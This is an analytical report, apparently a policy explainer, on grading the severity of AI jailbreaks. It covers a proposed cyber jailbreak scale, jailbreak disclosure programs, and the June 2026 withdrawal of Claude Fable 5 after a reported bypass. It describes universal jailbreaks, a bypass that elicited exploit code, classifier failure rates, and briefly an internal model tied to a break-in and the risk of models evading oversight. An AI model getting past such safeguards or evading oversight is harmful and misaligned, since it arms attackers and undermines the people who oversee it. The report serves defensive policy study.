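
The first of these seems the most important. A narrow, unreliable jailbreak will get a low total. But WannaCry and NotPetya both depended on a single leaked exploit, and if a narrow jailbreak produced another like it, the total would badly understate the danger.

After adding up the scores, a company's assessors can raise a jailbreak's provisional level if they judge the jailbreak to be worse than the total suggests, but they can't lower the level.

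### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the grade for the same output depends on when the model produces it. If a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, the capability gain is above zero, so the assessor considers the other three axes and gives the jailbreak a more severe grade. The jailbreak is CJS-0 if a present-day model finds the flaw, because the capability gain is now zero.

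The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given software vulnerability within the next 30 days. According to Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*, Log4Shell had an EPSS score of about 0.976 in February 2024, more than two years after it became public. Over 99.99% of published software vulnerabilities scored lower. A jailbreak that leads an attacker to such a flaw can still count as informational, because the jailbreak scale grades only what the jailbreak adds.

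In practice the change would be more gradual than in the example. For some time after a new flaw is discovered, only a few tools can detect it, so an assessor would have to decide when that ability has become widely available. An ability that only a restricted model has presumably shouldn't count, since most attackers can't use that model.

Discoverability also changes over time, but this usually raises the grade. A jailbreak that a researcher reports confidentially scores 0 on that axis, but it gets full marks if someone posts the technique online the next day. A CJS grade is therefore only meaningful with a date, and developers would need to regrade old jailbreaks as news of them spreads and other tools improve. The rule against lowering a grade can't be meant to prevent such regrading, since the grade falls to zero in the Log4Shell example.

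### How the scale compares with CVSS

Software companies already share a scale for severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each software vulnerability from 0 to 10. According to Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS Scoring Systems Amidst AI Safety and Security*, the US non-profit FIRST owns the system, and the current version, 4.0, takes into account how exploitable a flaw is and what impact it would have. Anthropic cites CVSS in a footnote as the kind of agreed standard that AI developers lack. Without one, a developer can't easily decide which jailbreak to fix first, and a government has no agreed point at which to step in.

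CVSS grades a flaw in a program, whose severity doesn't depend on whether attackers know about other flaws. CJS grades how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, so a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it. Anthropic also notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, which may be why its grounds for raising a grade include the lack of a quick fix.

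Resilient Cyber argues that the history of CVSS should be a warning. Companies and US agencies spent years using CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. The article cites research in which choosing by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Organizations that use EPSS can reportedly cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS with a decision framework as the basis for federal patching deadlines.

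CJS avoids part of this problem, because capability gain and discoverability both concern what attackers can get. But none of its four axes covers whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. Anthropic accounts for this in its response plans. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks, and it has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a case that severe. Making active use an explicit ground for raising the grade would be simpler.

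Resilient Cyber also wants a scale to reflect what the jailbroken model is connected to, since a customer service chatbot can do much less damage than an agent that controls a company's live systems. These connections matter a lot to a business worried that outsiders will manipulate its own AI. They seem less relevant to cyber misuse, because an attacker who wants Fable 5's help will connect the model to whatever tools the attack requires.

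### Other proposals

Four days before Anthropic outlined its scale, CNAS proposed that the US government assess jailbreaks on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of these overlap with Anthropic's. Universality is similar to breadth but extends beyond cyber. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the elicited content is, and content that is already available rates low. Diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique.

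Depth is whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange, for a longer conversation, or for extended work as an agent. CJS has no direct counterpart to it. Depth may be the most informative axis for operability, because a jailbreak that lasts through hours of agentic work could get the attacker an intrusion rather than just the advice in a single reply. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours. Anthropic's breadth axis partly covers depth, because a broader technique is more likely to work on every step of an attack. But a technique could work on many kinds of request and still fail partway through a long task.

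CNAS also reports how long expert testers spent looking for jailbreaks. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on one of its defenses had produced no universal jailbreak. Testing time is a reasonable but imperfect guide to how hard a jailbreak is to find. UK AISI's testers are among the best in the world, so most attackers would take longer, but attackers can copy a technique once somebody publishes it.

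Other groups had already tried scoring. 0DIN, whose bug bounty program rewards outsiders who report flaws, designed a scoring system that it compares to CVSS. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes it as a way to rank techniques across models, topics and scenarios. The company now uses it to sort hundreds of submissions a month, according to 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community*. The security organization OWASP is working on a broader system for AI flaws of every kind, including poisoned training data. Resilient Cyber's author, who has an interest as a founding member of the OWASP project, would like the jailbreak scales to merge with OWASP's.

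In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as CVSS-style and lists capability gains, scope, and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which closely match Anthropic's first three axes. The headline doesn't mention discoverability, but this is weak evidence that the Forum dropped it, because "easy to deploy" might cover both. The clearest change is in who is behind the proposal, since the Forum includes OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic did not name among its partners on the earlier draft. If all the members graded jailbreaks the same way, a CJS-3 at one company would mean roughly the same as a CJS-3 at another, but a proposal from an industry body doesn't commit its members to that.

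### Testing the safeguards as a whole

A severity grade describes only one jailbreak. Testers also measure how well a model's safeguards resist jailbreaks in general, because the grade doesn't show how many others exist or how hard they are to find.

Testers can judge how significant a jailbreak is by sending a model a large set of harmful requests and counting how often it gives harmful help. Oathout and colleagues, at the AI company Scale, used 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

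Under one recommended method, testers score the request and the response separately. A model that gives a vague, useless answer to a malicious request has done little harm, and so has one that gives a detailed answer to a legitimate question. The finding is serious when both scores are high. Testers also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, so a developer can't get a perfect result by blocking everything. They agree in advance on what counts as a violation, test the model as an agent that writes and runs code, and have cyber experts judge whether what it built is dangerous.

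A violation rate gives every harmful answer the same weight, so it is a poor measure of severity. A model that fails on 1% of prompts could be failing on the most dangerous ones.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing.

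"Held" means that FAR.AI's testers didn't break a safeguard under the conditions they tested. Within a week, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cited a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he presumably saw no contradiction between that jailbreak and the leaderboard. The leaderboard is still good evidence that some safeguards are much harder to beat than others, which would matter to an attacker.

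### Objections to the moving baseline

Anthropic says it grades jailbreaks against existing tools because blocking what every scanner already finds would hurt defenders and barely inconvenience attackers. This reasoning is convincing for any single jailbreak. But the scale has the same weakness as other measures of uplift, so every jailbreak in a long series could get a low grade even while attackers as a group gain a lot.

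When Anthropic judges how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, it counts other AI models among those tools. If an attacker can jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, as the test results suggest, anything that model can do is arguably available to attackers already, and a jailbreak that unblocks the same abilities in another company's model adds little. One developer's weak safeguards would therefore lower the severity rating of another developer's failures. That may be accurate as a measure of added harm, but it gives every company a reason to wait for others to improve.

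A fixed baseline would avoid this, as it does in OpenAI's biological threshold, but would soon produce absurd results. Finding Log4Shell today would still look like a major gain over the tools of 2021. A developer could instead publish both the CJS grade and a plain description of what the jailbroken model can do. The company could use the grade to decide how urgently to respond, and outsiders could use the descriptions to follow how the total capability of jailbroken models is growing.

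### Objections to developers grading themselves

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers mostly grade jailbreaks by rubrics that outsiders cannot see, and that a top-severity finding at one company "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. They think companies are tempted to understate the severity of jailbreaks because they like to advertise that their models withstood red teaming. Resilient Cyber raises a similar concern about the new scale, because the companies writing it also make the models it grades. It compares this to software makers running their own severity scores, which it says some do.

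The published draft addresses part of the criticism. Anthropic has asked academics, governments and the public for feedback, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the project and want other developers to join. Because the rubric is public, outsiders can argue that a jailbreak deserved a 3 for breadth rather than a 1. The rule against lowering a grade also removes one way to play down a finding.

The developer still chooses all four scores, which gives it room to influence the grade. A zero for capability gain determines the grade regardless of the other three. To check that zero, someone has to run the jailbreak, see what it produces, and find out whether other tools can produce the same thing. Outsiders usually can't do this because the developer has good reason to keep the technique secret. An independent assessor with access to the evidence would help most with this score.

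Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include every such case, so a pattern of low grades would eventually become visible. CNAS would go further and have the government assess jailbreaks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, and test it on other companies' models. This would address the conflict of interest and provide the cross-model testing that a capability gain score requires. But a government agency might have its own reasons to grade high or low, and it would need a rubric and some form of appeal as much as a company does.

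### Reporting a jailbreak

A jailbreak must be reported before anyone can grade it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer a concrete way to report one. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both companies run bug bounty programs that researchers must apply to join. Participants sign nondisclosure agreements that bar them from discussing their findings without permission. At Anthropic, the restriction covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

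Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting flaws. Google has argued that such programs are unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a technique and no assurance that anyone would act on a report. They also dispute Google's reasoning, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply.

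Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not neutral, since both have found dealing with developers frustrating and FAR.AI does safeguard testing for several of them. But their description of the programs' terms is easy to check, and they credit Anthropic with an exception. Its newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, on the reporting platform HackerOne, doesn't pay, but it is open to anyone and requires no nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may publish after agreeing on timing with the company, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the June dispute, and note that the company's program for biological and chemical weapons, where the risk is hardly smaller, remains closed.

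There is a case for some secrecy, because a technique posted before the developer has fixed it gets the maximum score for discoverability and attackers can use it right away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. They would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers notify governments and other affected companies. If the terms are too strict, some researchers will refuse to sign and will publish on social media instead, and others might sell what they find.

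Developers share some of this information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which should help when one technique works on several companies' models. Outside researchers are not part of that exchange. For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one rubric, notify every affected developer at once, and publish figures on how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar with reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, although developers are free to ignore the reports.

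## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and shut it down on June 12 after the US government imposed export controls. Within about a day of a jailbreak report reaching the White House and Anthropic, the government had in effect taken a widely used AI model off the market. The model returned on July 1 with an extra safety classifier. Anthropic and the government agree on most of the dates and roughly on what the jailbroken model did, but they disagree about how serious it was and who should have had to prove it.

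### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. At launch, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described Fable 5 as blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Anyone who took that literally would have seen any security work by Fable 5 as a safeguard failure, although Anthropic says it didn't expect the safeguards to block all routine defensive work.

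People close to Anthropic say the government knew about the release of Fable 5 in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes one as saying that the company had notified officials of the release several times and heard no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another told Reuters the government had helped test the model and approved its release. Both sources had an interest in making the later order look unfair.

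Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year the administration had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also relays a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Some news outlets named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order.

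Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two sources familiar with Amazon, who also said Jassy was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

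Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the problem.

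Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, wrote on Saturday that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., and its users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

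### The order and its legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere. US export rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it shut both models down for everyone.

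The government apparently intended the order to force the model's withdrawal. When Amodei said on a call that evening that the order meant the company couldn't offer the model, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it privately tell a company that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report published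 by NewsTimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials had separately told Anthropic that they believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the company said they gave only verbal evidence.

In July the government described its reasons differently. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the rules didn't require them to.

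The order's formal ground helps explain why it covered Mythos 5. Fear that foreign intelligence services might obtain the model could be a reason to take it away from vetted partners, especially after the dispute over the list of partners. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is not a reason to do so, because those partners already had Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards.

Lawyers doubted that the powers extended that far. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had also concluded that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. Customers use Fable 5 this way, by sending requests to Anthropic's servers. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.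 A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. All this means the government was improvising, though it has no bearing on whether the model was dangerous.

### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested the model on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. If she is right, the report contains no case of Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in real software. According to Mayer Brown's summary, press accounts at the time described a much bigger finding, that the bypass gave access to Mythos's ability to find zero-day flaws and write working exploits.

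In one case, Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's June 30 account. The company's earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, had mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known flaws. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that the model's ability to produce exploit code seemed to be what had alarmed the White House. Such code can be a starting point for an attack, and security teams also use it to understand what they need to protect. Producing it is a step beyond finding a flaw, but nobody has described the report as showing an intrusion into a network.

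Anthropic then gave the same material to other models. Many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All the models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the report could repeat the comparison.

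The comparison is good evidence that the output in the report gave attackers nothing new, which supports Anthropic's conclusion that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" in those cases. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced on harder material, because easy flaws don't distinguish strong models from weak ones, as Booz Allen found with its planted flaw.

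The most alarming claim, that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, is also the least supported. The news outlet Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected this. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks. Zvi cites later reporting in The Verge that the suspicion came from confusion with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

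Anthropic may have been able to check part of this, because it keeps customer data for 30 days and the model had been public for three. It did not say in either of its statements whether it searched those records for other people using the technique, or what it found.

| Claim | Who made it | Their interest | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 found software vulnerabilities and wrote one exploit demonstration | Amazon's researchers, as Anthropic describes their report | Anthropic had reason to play this down | Anthropic concedes it |
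| The flaws were already known or planted | Moussouris | Received the report from Anthropic and opposed the order | Anthropic also described the flaws as previously known |
| Weaker models can do the same | Anthropic | Wanted its product back on sale | Named models, and agreement from the experts' open letter |
| The bypass gave access to Mythos's dangerous abilities | Sacks and other officials | Defending the order | An inference from the Amazon report |
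| A Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources in Semafor | Unknown | None reported |
| The government approved the launch | A person close to Anthropic | Defending the company | None reported |

### The security experts' open letter

Stamos organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Early signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos, a security researcher at Nvidia and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. About 40 people had signed by the first Sunday evening, according to Axios, and more than 80 had signed soon afterwards, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

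The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They wrote that people could get the same results from GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi. They also disputed that Mythos-class models were unique. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that AI had been "generating working exploits at superhuman levels since last year".

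That last argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own. On June 30 the company described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It argued that Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities out of reach. Stamos seems closer to Anthropic on this than to his own letter, since he told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. The safeguards hardly matter if the signatories are right about Mythos, but if Anthropic is right, they matter a great deal and the government had good reason to care whether they worked.

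Moussouris writes that her fellow signatories had not yet read the Amazon report. Their letter is therefore better evidence of what defenders need than of what the researchers found. Many of them use these models at work, which gives them expertise and a stake in keeping access.

The order harmed defenders, though the harm is hard to measure. Defense One (2026) reported that some NSA analysts learned they would lose access to Mythos because of the order, although the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. According to reports that Zvi quotes, the British prime minister asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, and the US refused. The security writer Schneier (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that the order wouldn't help, because the problem is the general growth of AI capabilities and not one particular model.

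### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the two sides were at an impasse. On Thursday Politico reported that they were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak posed a serious danger.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the organizations as US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter crediting the company with "significant progress" and reports that he found appropriate safeguards in place. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline,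 and Axios couldn't establish exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the worry was who could use the model, since the government could vet a short list of organizations but not the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

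The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognize the behavior in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It gives no figure for variations on the technique. Even with the original technique, an attacker with a 1% chance on each of 100 independent attempts would get past the classifier at least once about 63% of the time, though Anthropic's monitoring might well notice that many attempts.

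Requests blocked by the new classifier still go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block them too, users may get much the same answer from the older model. The classifier would be more useful if the technique could also have reached abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, but Anthropic says the report showed no evidence of this. The classifier may have done more to satisfy the government than to reduce the risk.

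Anthropic concedes that the change also makes the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how much more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense, and that most of the organizations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She had predicted during the shutdown that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic's admission at least partly supports her prediction.

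According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats this but relies on Anthropic's account. Anthropic had just got its product back and had every reason to choose the most flattering summary. Still, misquoting CAISI would have been a considerable risk, because CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. If the summary is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government ordered the model off the market.

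### Is any jailbreak enough?

Much of the dispute is about what standard a model should have to meet. Officials reportedly insisted that Anthropic build guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious. Coinlive reported secondhand that he warned of "cyber weapon operability", though the wording may be a translation. On this view, it doesn't matter much what Amazon's researchers did with the bypass, because the safeguards were the only barrier between the public and a model Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release.

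Anthropic, which doubts that any model can resist every jailbreak, replied that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This slightly overstates the effect, because the government could hold Mythos-level models to a near-impossible standard and leave weaker ones alone. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. But other companies were bound to reach that level, and the standard would then amount to a near-ban on releasing leading models to the public.

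The government also doesn't seem to have applied such a standard consistently. If any jailbreak was enough, officials who had read about UK AISI's jailbreak in Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 had grounds to object before Amazon called. The government then let Fable 5 return on July 1 with safeguards that, by Anthropic's figures, still don't block the reported technique every time.

### Does uplift have to be shown?

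Anthropic and the signatories seem to have made a different comparison from officials, and both comparisons can be correct. Anthropic and the signatories judged the jailbreak by its uplift, and it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Officials seem to have looked at the model behind the safeguards, which was more capable than any other on the market.

Zvi thinks the order was absurd, but he offers what he considers the best argument for it, which is that if a bear gets out of its cage and only eats some flowers, the problem is still that it got out. He doesn't believe the bear got out in this case, and he proposes a way to check. Testers would take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it through Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, while others tried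 with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better than they did, the safeguards had held where it mattered.

Testing the technique on a flaw that weaker models can't handle seems like the right experiment, and it would have been more informative than Anthropic's comparison. A failure wouldn't prove that no variation on the technique could work, but a success would have done much to justify the government's alarm. Anthropic's June 30 account doesn't report such a test.

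Anthropic and its partners later drafted the CJS scale, which settles the question in Anthropic's favor by giving the lowest grade to a jailbreak with no capability gain. One of those partners is Amazon, whose report set off the dispute and whose finding might count as informational under the scale.

### Who has to prove it?

The government put the burden on Anthropic. A source familiar with its thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. This is arguably reasonable in an emergency, because the developer can turn a model back on within hours, but nobody can take back an exploit that an attacker has already obtained. Zvi accepts a version of this argument. He thinks the White House needs the power to demand a takedown and should get some deference if it claims an emergency,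 and that Anthropic should have complied while it argued its case.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Senator Warner, who has warned loudly about Mythos, made a similar point to CyberScoop. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order. They asked whether the capability was unique to one model, whether the department had tested others by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. A company that doesn't know what it must do to get controls lifted can't really meet its burden of proof, however good its safeguards are.

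The burden of proof could also grow over time. A government with thin evidence of a serious danger might be justified in demanding a short pause, but it should have to produce better evidence for each further week. By that standard, the June 12 demand is easier to defend than the 18 days of controls that followed. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was public in outline from the first night, and officials could have responded with their own test.

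The government testing that CNAS proposes for reported jailbreaks would have required officials to grade the jailbreak's severity before choosing a response. Milder responses include having the developer patch the jailbreak or correct its safeguards more broadly. Stronger ones include limiting access to users with verified identities and, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. If a jailbreak gave many people dangerous abilities, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defenses. In June, the government went within a day from asking for the model to be fixed or withdrawn to issuing an order that cut off public access, while the severity of the jailbreak was still in dispute.

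## How developers use the assessments to decide release and access

Developers make most release decisions themselves because governments rarely order a model off the market, as the US did with Fable 5 in June. After assessing a model, a developer has five options, each needing different evidence: release it to everyone with ordinary safeguards, release it with stronger ones, offer it only to vetted users, keep it for its own staff, or stop using it until the safeguards improve.

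| Choice | What the developer needs evidence of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General release | The model stays below the threshold even with its safeguards off | OpenAI's models of April 2025 |
| General release with stronger safeguards | Determined users can't get at the dangerous abilities | Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Vetted users only | The users are who they claim to be, and defenders gain more than attackers would from a leak | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Cyber |
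| Internal use only | The company can contain and monitor the model | GPT-6 Astra before its release |
| No further use for now | A safeguard has failed, or nobody can yet show that it works | OpenAI's pause in September 2026 |

Capability tests mostly determine whether a developer can release a model without evidence about safeguards, users or containment. If the model crosses the threshold with its safeguards off, the developer needs that evidence, which tends to be weaker than a capability result. Anyone who reruns a benchmark should get roughly the same score, but whether a classifier keeps blocking misuse depends on how hard people try to get past it.

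Keeping a model in-house also carries risks. The main model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Outsiders also learn less about internal models. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, but internal ones only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

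### One Anthropic model, two products

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to vetted organizations. These were 11 partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) bases the decision mainly on what the model had done to real software. In a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without exposing it.

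Anthropic argued that models this capable would soon spread, perhaps to developers who cared less about safety, so defenders needed a head start. It also lacked safeguards good enough for a general release, and planned to test new ones first on an upcoming Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. That order is sensible, but attackers have less reason to work hard against a weaker model, so the trial may have made the safeguards look better than they were.

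In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. CyberScoop's report on the expansion still described the company as unwilling to release Mythos-class models to the public because the safeguards weren't sufficient. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the release came less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were enough.

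Without its safeguards, the model was no safer than Mythos Preview, and it was better at cyber tasks. The decision to release it therefore rested almost entirely on the new safeguards and the thousands of hours testers had spent trying to break them. Anthropic must have been preparing the launch while it was still ruling out a public release, or soon after it stopped, so its public statements were a poor guide to what it would do next.

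Anthropic has kept the same split through version 5.2, released in November. Benchmark results in its *Claude Mythos 5.2* help show how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. Researchers who don't work on cyber or biology may hardly notice the safeguards.

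The same page lists a score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, but no score for Fable 5.2. Fable's score would be more relevant to a public release, but even a zero would show only that Fable refuses open requests. The most useful figure would measure what testers can get from Fable when they try to jailbreak it.

Those results also suggest that Anthropic does not base access only on how dangerous a model is. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, above the 61.7% of Mythos 5.1. Yet anyone can use Opus 5.5 with safeguards on, while Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a small set of vetted organizations. By the autumn, what a user could do depended more on the safeguards Anthropic applied to that user than on the model.

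### Permission for a type of work

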